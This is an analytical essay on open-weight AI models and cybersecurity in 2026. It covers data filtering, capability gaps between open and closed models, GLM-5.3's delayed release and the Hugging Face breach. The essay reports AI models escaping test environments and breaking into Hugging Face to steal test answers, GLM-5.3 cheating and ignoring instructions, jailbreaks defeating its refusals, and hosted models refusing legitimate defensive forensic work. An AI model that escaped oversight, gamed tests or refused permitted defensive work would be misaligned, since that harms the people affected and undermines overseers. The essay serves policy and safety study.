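O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers to test whether filtered models could use facts supplied in the prompt. The models did well when given the relevant abstract, because they could still read and reason about information they had never learned. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstract, but none of the defences held when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the facts in the prompt.

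This is a serious limit, because many models can now search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search engine can find the dangerous information, a person could find it without the model. That is a fair argument about a single fact, but building a weapon requires many facts, and a novice may not know which ones to look for. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than other people do, and suggest that the same may be true of models. If so, a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge would be less useful to a novice, even with access to the whole web. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

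The models in the experiment were also far smaller than those that worry governments. Kimi K3 has more than 400 times as many weights as they did, and they had no training in following instructions or working as agents. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from harmless text.

### Why Kimi K3.1 Pro could still hack

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers on 23 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the company had reason to be cautious because K3 had escaped an isolated test environment in August and looked up the test's answers online.

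While developing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot noticed that the model's hacking ability rose steadily with more post-training. The company attributed some of this ability to security material mixed into general training data and some to security tasks in the reinforcement learning (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot removed both for the public version but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with normal defences switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choice.

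| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |

The removals doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But they took away only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

Much of the remaining skill probably came from ordinary programming. To write an exploit, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what a program does with its memory, and keep trying when something fails, as a good programmer does when fixing a bug. Removing all training material labelled "security" leaves these abilities in place. Moonshot wanted K3.1 Pro to excel at programming, and it scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, nearly matching Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

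Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3's weights, so the new model also inherited whatever K3 had learned in its initial training. The removals apparently came too late to affect that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, the filtered models were never trained on the documents.

The test prompt included the source code and a hint, so the model didn't have to remember anything about the particular flaw. This resembles the biology questions that came with an abstract, except that real attackers also have the source code whenever they target open-source software.

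Someone could also try to restore the lost skill by fine-tuning the model on security tasks. Moonshot's unrestricted version shows how much skill such training can add, and suitable material is easier to find than data on biological weapons. Wallace and colleagues, for example, built their hacking dataset from public competitions. An attacker with a private copy can also give the model more than three attempts.

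Even so, Moonshot's comparison is useful because it separates the effect of the removals from the model's general ability. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar policy of excluding exploit collections, malicious code and practical hacking advice from training. It rates Beam's hacking ability as "competent but clearly bounded", a modest rating that could be due to either the missing data or a weaker model.

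Removing a model's ability to help attackers matters more when the model doesn't refuse to help them. K3 helped with exploits and offensive operations without objecting when the British and American government institutes tested it, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### Staying just behind the frontier

According to Maier, Moonshot's principle was that open weights should not extend the overall frontier of hacking ability. Moonshot did not claim that K3.1 Pro was harmless, but said it was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also said capability should spread gradually so that defenders can use it too, for example to check old code that rarely gets a security review.

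On Moonshot's test, the removals were just large enough to move K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's rival open model to below it. If that ranking is right, the release gave attackers little that they couldn't already download. But the principle sets no upper limit on how dangerous a released model can be. Each time closed developers release a model that is better at hacking, an open-weight developer may publish a stronger one a few months later. The principle therefore delays releases, much as Z.ai did when it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks.

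A fixed limit would have been much harder to meet. To bring K3.1 Pro down to K3's level, Moonshot might have had to give up much of the programming ability customers wanted. The reduction would also have made the model less useful to defenders, who need many of the same skills to confirm that a flaw is real.

### Modular training

Dario Amodei has pointed to modular training as a promising way to make open weights safer. It aims to confine what a model learns about a dangerous subject to a separate set of weights. The developer can delete that set before publication and keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted users. With ordinary data filtering, the developer would have to train two models to get the same result.

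O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement for closed models. A developer could train a model without the dangerous knowledge and give only trusted users access to a database that contains it. This relies on the model's ability to use missing facts supplied in a prompt, which is the same weakness attackers exploit.

Modular training would leave that weakness in the published version, since people could still supply the facts themselves after the developer deletes a module. They could also fine-tune the model to relearn the subject. The method seems better suited to specialised biology than to hacking, because a developer can't delete the ability to understand code and still sell a good programming model.

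### What the 2026 reviews leave open

Tse and colleagues consider filtering one of the most durable defences available for open weights, but not a complete one. Methods that try to make a finished model forget a subject are much weaker. Researchers have undone some of the best by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

Casper and colleagues describe a mixed record for filtering too. It seems to work best when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering, and less well for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this may be because precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can pick up rudeness almost anywhere. Casper and colleagues still consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defence, and Moonshot's result suggests it will be difficult.

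Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computing power the filtering used, so outsiders struggle to tell why one filter worked and another didn't. Filters must also handle many languages, and images as well as text. Nobody can yet reliably predict which abilities a model will gain from a given set of documents.

A developer may not discover that a filter failed until training ends. It then has to pay for another training run, keep the weights private, or publish a model that is more dangerous than it intended.

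## GLM-5.3: open weights held back for two weeks

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights about two weeks later, after testing their security and strengthening the safeguards. The model had become better at hacking than the company expected. A few security partners got access first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had ever before publicly cited safety as a reason to delay releasing its weights.

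GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of the improvement came from further post-training. Z.ai deliberately had the model practise finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The model also became unexpectedly better at exploiting them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, is therefore only partly right to describe the hacking skill as "emergent".

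Z.ai reported these scores:

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find known flaws in source code and confirm them | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | Get as far as possible towards a working attack on 41 browser flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym | Complete as many of 869 attack-building tasks as possible in two hours / six hours | 29 / 39 | 105 / 130 | 181 / 247 | 216 / 293 |

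GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym is about ten tasks out of 1,507, which is too few to show that it is better at finding flaws. On the other two tests, GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at building attacks, but still well behind the best closed models.

The model card attributes the Mythos 5 scores to Fable 5, the public version with safeguards. Reuters attributes them to Mythos 5, which is more plausible because Fable 5 forwarded risky cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, which scored only 40 percent on ExploitBench.

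In September, the US government's CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop attack code was more than double that of GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* (2026).

### What happened during the delay

Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals could help prevent misuse of downloaded copies.

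The public record doesn't show whether Z.ai improved those refusals during the two weeks. The model card describes the benchmark test conditions in detail but includes no safety results or list of changes made before release. The weights came out around the end of August. On 6 October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that they had been public for more than a month (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

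If Z.ai did strengthen the refusals, they were still weak. Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) found that simple techniques got past them 64 to 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026) reported that versions of GLM-5.3 without safeguards were soon circulating online.

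The delay also covered less than the announcement suggested. Z.ai was already selling access to GLM-5.3 through its own servers, though it said only verified users would get the most sensitive cybersecurity functions. It also seems to have published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, before those of the full model, since a DeepLearning.AI article reported Flash's release and listed the full model's weights as still to come.

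Flash has 320 billion weights, compared with the full model's 753 billion, so it is cheaper to run. Le Fil IA reports that Anthropic found Flash could build a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. If so, holding back the larger model gave browser makers less than two weeks of extra time.

Z.ai's scheme for verified users has a similar weakness. It could restrict GLM-5.3's most sensitive functions only until Z.ai published the weights, whereas Anthropic can limit Mythos to approved customers for as long as it likes. Z.ai acknowledged that after publication it could no longer control how people modified or used the model.

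It argued that this was worth accepting because open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too, and a few closed developers shouldn't decide who gets them. It launched the model alongside Open Source Shield, which audits selected open-source projects and gives defenders access. Wagner compared the plan to Project Glasswing "with Chinese characteristics". The plan is a reasonable answer to Glasswing's narrow membership.

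### Measuring the preparation window

The preparation window is the time between a capability's first appearance in closed models and its arrival in open-weight ones. Defenders who can use the closed models have that long to repair their software. Testers measure the window by evaluating an open-weight model and then looking up when a closed model first performed equally well.

AISI did this in July for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography, attacking websites and working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen of the tasks were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, and eight needed an expert with at least ten years' experience.

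GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. CAISI had found a similar result. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, while V4-Pro did worse than another closed model seven months older. AISI therefore put the overall gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

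The open models were also much cheaper. One run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on the short tasks that both solved every time. An attacker with a weaker but cheaper model can afford many more attempts, so the gap in months may understate how close the open models are in practice. These costs are based on the developers' advertised prices, and running a private copy would cost a different amount.

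AISI tested the models on only a few simulated networks, which had no staff or security software trying to stop the attack. When a model got stuck, AISI couldn't always tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill or had lost track of a long task. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would soon reproduce the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. Kimi K3 did not reproduce them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests run a week after K3's launch, before Moonshot had published the weights. K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, but it never reached the final stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target.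 With their outer safeguards switched off, the most capable closed models reached that stage for an average of 20 of the benchmark's 41 flaws.

K3 did better on The Last Ones, completing 17 steps on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. That is worrying for a business with old software and no security staff, though the simulation was built with a route to the end, which a real network may not have.

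By Blanco's account of the Anthropic tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If the attempts were independent, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. K3's failure on ExploitBench is therefore a poor guide to GLM-5.3, though DeepLearning.AI read K3 fairly when it cited that failure as a sign that the alarm over open models might exceed the threat.

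| Open-weight model | Measure | Closed model or models at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's short tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's exploit tests | Mythos Preview | Almost 5 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | The best closed models at the time | 6–7 months |

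The last estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI. It is compatible with Anthropic's result because a model can nearly catch up at writing exploits and still be further behind in cybersecurity overall. A browser maker should plan for the shorter gap, since attackers can use whichever skill the models gain first.

The gap also differs between organisations. The first Glasswing partners got Mythos Preview on 7 April, almost five months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. The organisations that joined on 2 June had less than three months. A hospital that Anthropic never admitted had no time with Mythos, and gained from the window only if its software suppliers used it.

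### Two weeks against the time repairs take

The announcement of GLM-5.3 came 129 days after the launch of Mythos Preview. Z.ai then held back the weights for about 14 more days, lengthening the gap by roughly a tenth.

The serious flaws that Mythos Preview found also took an average of two weeks each to fix. PHP's developers needed about ten weeks to fix PHP2Shell, and half the servers first found vulnerable to Heartbleed were still vulnerable after two months. A maintainer who learned of a flaw on 14 August might have fixed it by the end of the month, but many users would not have installed the fix by then.

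Z.ai's own figures show the same problem. At launch, the company said that Chinese security teams working with its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. It had disclosed 53 and was keeping the other 2,383 secret, according to news.baeke.info (2026). Maintainers would have had to deal with about 170 a day before the weights came out. Some of the secret flaws may already have had fixes, since finders often wait for users to install a repair before publishing the details, but it is unlikely that most did.

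But two weeks is long enough to test a model. AISI and CAISI published preliminary results for K3 seven days after its launch and four days before its weights came out. CAISI did not publish its assessment of GLM-5.3 until 17 September, after the weights were public. Z.ai could have made the delay more useful by giving a government institute access on 14 August and waiting for the results before releasing the weights, even if no more flaws had been fixed.

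A longer delay would have helped defenders more, but Z.ai could not have held the weights back indefinitely. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, another model with strong hacking skills, on 4 November. Waiting until then would have added only about ten more weeks, and Z.ai would have lost customers to rivals. Developers would have to agree on a common delay to gain much more time, but one group can easily undo such an agreement, as the GPT-2 case showed.

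The delay also disadvantages defenders outside the partner programme. An open-source maintainer who doesn't qualify for early access can't use the model to check a repair until its release. Z.ai's argument for openness is strongest for these maintainers, but they get the model on the same day as attackers, so they have no head start.

### The evidence of harm

Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase malicious users' ability to hack, though they said defenders can benefit too. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in finding an open model dangerous, and such a finding also makes its policy of restricting Mythos look wise. Three days after the announcement, Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which also sells closed models, had warned that such open models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

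Their warnings also have support from organizations that don't compete with Z.ai. According to Le Fil IA, CAISI's tests supported Anthropic's findings. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack simulations at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

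In separate tests, Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored its instructions. Pogorelec (2026) reported this as cheating in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Z.ai had tried to train the model not to take shortcuts of this kind. The fault could trouble honest users, such as a security team that needs to know a model will stay away from part of a live network when told to.

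These tests measured GLM-5.3's capabilities, not how people have used it. Lambert argued in October that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model since its release, and that this weakened the case for banning open models.

His point deserves some weight, because investigators would have noticed a wave of large, visible attacks even without knowing that GLM-5.3 was behind it. But a month is a short time, and spies try to remain unnoticed for much longer. An attacker who runs a private copy also leaves no records with Z.ai, so investigators may find the stolen data and the malicious software without ever learning which model wrote the software.

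The evidence about misuse is much better for closed models, because their developers can watch for it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a suspected Russian espionage group planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rebuilt it until the software no longer detected it. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

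Anthropic also found criminals it suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. In one case, they collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another, an attacker spent roughly three weeks using a victim's stolen key to an AI service to attack other organisations. Central monitoring can therefore stop misuse, but sometimes only after a lot of damage has been done.

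These hackers used Anthropic's less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Fable or Mythos. Much of their success came from stolen passwords, fake login pages and how quickly AI could sort through what they took. Anthropic wrote that AI's effect across all stages of an attack is a bigger risk than its ability to write exploits.

Saxe made a similar argument about open models in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He wrote that most of the criminal economy has no single bottleneck, but that a private AI agent could speed up many of its tasks. If he is right, ExploitBench is the wrong test for when models become dangerous. GLM-5.2 scored poorly on it but may already have been good enough for much of what the ShinyHunters suspects did with Claude.

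There is less evidence of attacks that used open models. The attacker who breached South Korean banks used a tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, and the group that broke into firewalls through PHP2Shell used DeepSeek and Kimi along with Claude Code. Axios reported in August that the security company Dream had found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. But open-source agents can run on closed models, so the attack may not have involved open weights.

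The number of cases on each side is not evidence that closed models do more harm, because Anthropic can count the attackers it catches, while nobody is in a position to catch an attacker using GLM-5.3 at home. The cases show that withholding weights is not enough to keep a model away from spies and criminals. The advantage of a closed model is that its developer can discover the misuse, ban the account and warn the victims.

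### When each release raises the baseline

Z.ai could point out that stronger closed models already existed and that some open-weight models were close behind GLM-5.3 at finding flaws. Moonshot later used a similar argument for K3.1 Pro. This argument faces the "boiling frog" objection that each release raises the baseline for the next, so small increases can add up to a large one that nobody would have accepted in a single step.

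The ExploitBench scores show how quickly this can happen. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 percent in June, K3 scored 32.2 percent in July and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent in August. Moonshot could fairly have called K3's increase of about eight points modest. GLM-5.3's increase is harder to call small, since it scored 22 points higher than K3 and 30 points higher than GLM-5.2 had about ten weeks earlier.

Defenders of open release can reply that marginal risk is still the right measure for a single decision, because a developer can only choose what its own release will change. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 private, K3 would still have been available, and so the risk it had already added would have remained.

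They can also reply that defenders use each model to repair software between releases, so an exploit that works in June may be useless by August. A model that scores 54 percent on old flaws is less dangerous if everyone has fixed those flaws.

The first reply works for Z.ai but not for a government that can set rules for many developers. Each company may be right that its own release changes little, even though the releases together change a lot. A government could instead impose a fixed baseline, but it would have to decide how much total risk to accept. It would also need other governments to do the same, or developers elsewhere would keep raising the risk.

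The evidence so far on how much repairs offset the growing risk is not encouraging. In November, Anthropic knew of patches for only about 12 percent of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects. Large companies have probably done better with their own products. But as long as flaws accumulate faster than maintainers can fix them, a stronger model has more to exploit, and the increases in risk add up.

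### What governments can do after publication

A government can't recall GLM-5.3. Its page on Hugging Face showed more than 410,000 downloads in a month and listed 37 compressed versions made to run on less memory. An order to take down the page would mainly deter casual users.

Companies that run the model for paying customers are easier to regulate. Many users will rent access because the full model needs several expensive processors. A government can require hosts within its borders to screen requests, identify customers and report attacks. These rules won't stop an intelligence service with its own machines, and an ordinary criminal may use a foreign host or a smaller model, but they could still make misuse more expensive and leave investigators some records.

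Governments can also tell defenders what to expect. A bank can use results like those from CAISI and Japan's institute to decide which systems to repair first, although the tests couldn't make GLM-5.3 less capable. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to improve their basic security and use AI in their defences. Governments could also pay open-source maintainers to fix flaws, or set deadlines for hospitals and power companies to install repairs. These measures would help against every model, including closed and future ones.

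Before a model's weights are published, a government has more power over a developer on its own territory than over a foreign one. The United States could make testing a condition of release for American companies, but it has no such authority over Z.ai in Beijing. It can restrict the company's access to chips or tell American businesses not to use its models, but neither would do much to stop foreign attackers from downloading them. The Chinese government could have ordered Z.ai to wait longer than two weeks. It has also reportedly considered limiting foreign access, which would keep weights from foreign defenders as well as attackers.

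## The Hugging Face breach: defenders refused by closed models

In July 2026, the model-hosting company Hugging Face investigated a break-in to its own systems. The closed models it tried first refused much of the work, so its staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines.

The intruders turned out to be OpenAI's models, which the company was testing for hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. In a campaign from 9 to 13 July, they escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Nobody directed them. OpenAI (2026) did not announce until 21 July that its models were responsible.

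### Why the hosted models refused

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an investigation of more than 17,000 recorded events. The investigators wanted to know what the intruder had done, which credentials (passwords, keys and the tokens that programs use to log in) it had touched and which of its actions were decoys. Reading everything by hand would have taken days, so the team wanted AI agents to do it and first tried frontier models that run on their developers' servers.

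For analysis, the team had to submit records full of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the channels through which the intruder controlled hijacked machines. Providers' safeguards are designed to detect this kind of material. A victim who asks what a piece of malicious code did may send the same code as an attacker who wants to improve it. Explaining the situation doesn't settle who is asking, because an attacker can pretend to be a victim. The providers couldn't tell the difference, and their safeguards blocked the requests.

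Hugging Face did not at first name the models that refused. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Willison (2026) had guessed in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that OpenAI's models were among those that refused, but both of the models Hugging Face later named were Anthropic's.

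OpenAI's public models might not have done better. The computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote in The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* that his team asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to review the security of its own open-source project. One stopped early, and the other proposed handing the job to a weaker model.

Fable 5 had returned with stricter safeguards about a week before the breach. That may not explain the refusals, since Opus refused too. David Sacks complained that "The guardrails actually impaired defensive security." He was right about this case, but the complaint was awkward coming from him, because in June he had accused Anthropic of refusing to fix a flaw in Fable's safeguards. A developer that can lose its product overnight because its safeguards are too weak has a strong reason to make them too strict.

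### What the team did with GLM-5.2

Hugging Face followed its disclosure on 27 July with *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline that also covers the investigation. According to ZenML's summary of the timeline, *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), the team ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 on its own servers. This version stores most weights in about four bits each, so it needs roughly half the memory of the version CAISI tested.

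The intruder hid much of the stolen data by cutting it into pieces, scrambling them with a key and compressing the result. As noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains, an ordinary search of the logs therefore missed most of the exposed secrets. GLM-5.2 helped the investigators work out the method and recover the key, which had leaked into the logs, so they could decode the data and find about four times as many secrets. The model also helped them build a tool for browsing the intruder's actions.

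Hugging Face estimates that the AI analysis took hours instead of days, but nobody did the same work by hand to compare. The additional secrets are better evidence that the model was useful, because a password that investigators overlook may still work for the attacker. The number of additional secrets somewhat overstates the benefit, though. Hugging Face also replaced credentials for systems that the intruder had not directly entered, which would have disabled some of those secrets anyway.

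The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) wrote that Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to detect the breach, but the disclosure mentions the model only for the later analysis. Staff stopped the attack by shutting down the vulnerable service and cutting off network access. They could have done so sooner if the AI-based monitoring system that detected the intrusion had rated it as urgent and alerted the people on call. On a single Saturday, the intruder carried out 44 percent of its actions. The failed alert probably did Hugging Face more harm than the refusals.

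The analysis also didn't identify the attacker. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI worked that out on 20 July. OpenAI had found some Hugging Face credentials while investigating a break-in to its own systems, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

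### Keeping the evidence in house

The records contained credentials, some of which may still have worked when the investigation began. Sending the records to a hosted model would have put a copy on another company's servers. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days.

Hugging Face wrote that no attacker data and none of the credentials left its environment. This can only be true of the work with GLM-5.2. The team had tried hosted models first and had presumably sent them at least some attack data, because a provider can't block a request without receiving it.

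At that point Hugging Face also didn't know who was behind the attack. If it had asked OpenAI for help, it would have sent the evidence to the company whose models had attacked it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that those models were also breaking further into OpenAI's research systems between 13 and 19 July. OpenAI found no effect on customer data, so the evidence would probably have been safe, but Hugging Face couldn't have checked that in mid-July.

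Only organisations that run the model themselves get this protection. If Hugging Face had rented GLM-5.2 from a hosting company, it might have avoided the refusals, but the records would still have gone to an outsider. Hugging Face also had the processors and expertise to set up a very large model at short notice. A reader commenting on the disclosure asked whether smaller companies would be helpless in the same situation. Another replied that four small Nvidia desktop machines could run GLM-5.2 well enough for this kind of work. Many companies may be able to afford that setup, but most would also need to hire someone who knows how to use it.

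### The case for a model nobody else can switch off

Hugging Face advised defenders to choose a capable model they can run on their own machines, and test it before an attack. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune open models had let his team work "without asking anyone's permission".

A defender can't be sure in advance what a provider will block, and the attacker can keep working while the defender appeals a refusal. A provider can also flag the defender's account, retire the model or be ordered to withdraw it. The argument is therefore that defenders need at least one capable model that no company or government can take away, which in practice means one with downloadable weights.

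The breach prompted a bill that would strengthen this argument. On 23 July two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the breach as an example of the danger. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that large developers would have to be able to suspend their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. Such an order might stop a runaway model, but it could also cut off people who are using a hosted model to defend against one, as the June order cut vetted defenders off from Mythos 5.

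Hugging Face managed with a less capable model than the attacker's, although Delangue said that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind closed models in hacking, and the main attacker was stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released. GLM-5.2 was still good enough to decode the records, probably because explaining an attack that has already happened is easier than inventing one. I think the case is therefore a good argument for keeping competent open-weight models available, but a weak one for publishing the weights of the best hacking models.

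Those who make the argument most forcefully often have something to gain. Hugging Face's business depends on open models. Mari DeGrazia, in *When Frontier Models Say No*, recommends local models for investigating break-ins and teaches a course on using them. But she advises against relying on local models alone, since commercial ones are usually better. And Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

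### Vetted access arranged beforehand

Hugging Face might not have needed an open model if a closed developer had already approved its security team. By 21 July OpenAI had added Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for vetted defenders, which suggests that OpenAI thought so too.

*Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, by OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology, argues persuasively that the model could have done the analysis but the provider couldn't verify who was asking for it or where the logs came from. If Hugging Face had been able to prove its identity and show that the logs came from its own systems, the provider could have allowed this one kind of analysis without lowering its safeguards for everyone else. OpenMined is promoting its own technology for such proofs, but an ordinary vetting programme could provide much of the same assurance.

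A company that applies for access only after discovering an intruder will probably get its answer too late. The Hugging Face intrusion lasted about four and a half days, whereas some organisations spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview. Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at the training company SANS, argues that "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, but Lee helped write it and warns readers to discount his enthusiasm for it.

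Vetted access arranged months earlier would have avoided the delay, and it might well have been enough for the analysis Hugging Face wanted. But the credentials would still have left the company, and the provider could still have withdrawn access. A large company can afford both vetted access and a model of its own. A small company that can have only one of them has to decide whether it is more worried about the quality of the analysis or about losing control of its data.

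### The attacker can download it too

Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 without proving its good intentions, and a criminal can do the same. CAISI had found that the model never refused when asked to build browser attacks. No provider could see what Hugging Face was doing with the model, which protected its credentials, but the same privacy would hide an attacker's commands.

DeGrazia thinks attackers are probably using open-weight models already. If so, a defender who avoids GLM-5.2 only gives up a useful tool. That is a good reason to use a model whose weights are already public, but it doesn't show that the next, more capable model should be public too.

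Developers of closed models could also make their safeguards more precise. Hugging Face complained in its timeline that the hosted models' safeguards treated taking an exploit apart the same as launching one. A provider could let a customer decode commands that someone has already used and still block requests for new exploits. This would help attackers a little, since they also study other people's malware, but much less than a model that builds attacks on request.

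### One incident in an unusual setting

In the Hugging Face breach, the attackers used closed models and the defenders used open ones. This is the reverse of what people who worry about open weights usually expect, as the security company Sophos observed in *When the attacker is an AI agent*. Ng made this reversal the centre of his case for open models in *When guardrails go wrong*.

A single reversal shows that the expected pattern has exceptions, but not which pattern is more common. Several features of this case are unlikely to recur often. The victim was a company with many AI specialists that already hosted GLM-5.2's weights. The attacker was a model trying to cheat on a test, and its owner later came forward and helped with the investigation. A speaker on a SANS panel about the breach warned against drawing general conclusions from such rare circumstances and against making policy "at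 panic speed".

To find out how often open models help defenders, researchers would need to record, for many break-ins, whether closed models refused the defenders' requests, how long the refusals delayed them, and whether an open model solved the problem. Companies rarely publish such details.

### A withheld model that got out

The breach is stronger evidence against a different claim, that a dangerous model is contained as long as its developer doesn't release it. The main attacker was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public or about to be, played a smaller part.

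The withheld model was in one respect more dangerous than a released one, because OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses in its public products. It wanted to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI later found that, in the same kind of evaluation, giving a model the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get could reduce how often it attacked the surrounding infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The company also had not run its monitoring of models' written reasoning on the original tests. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

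Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. An internal team noticed in late May that a model was getting internet access it wasn't supposed to have, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how serious the problem was.

Because OpenAI held the only copies of the model, it could deactivate and encrypt the model after the breach and restrict researchers' access to it. The incident therefore does not show that publishing the model would have been safer. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open ones, to reach similar capabilities soon.

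Outsiders could not examine the withheld model without OpenAI's help, so the company asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, for an independent assessment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report. The three researchers had worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they note it in the report.

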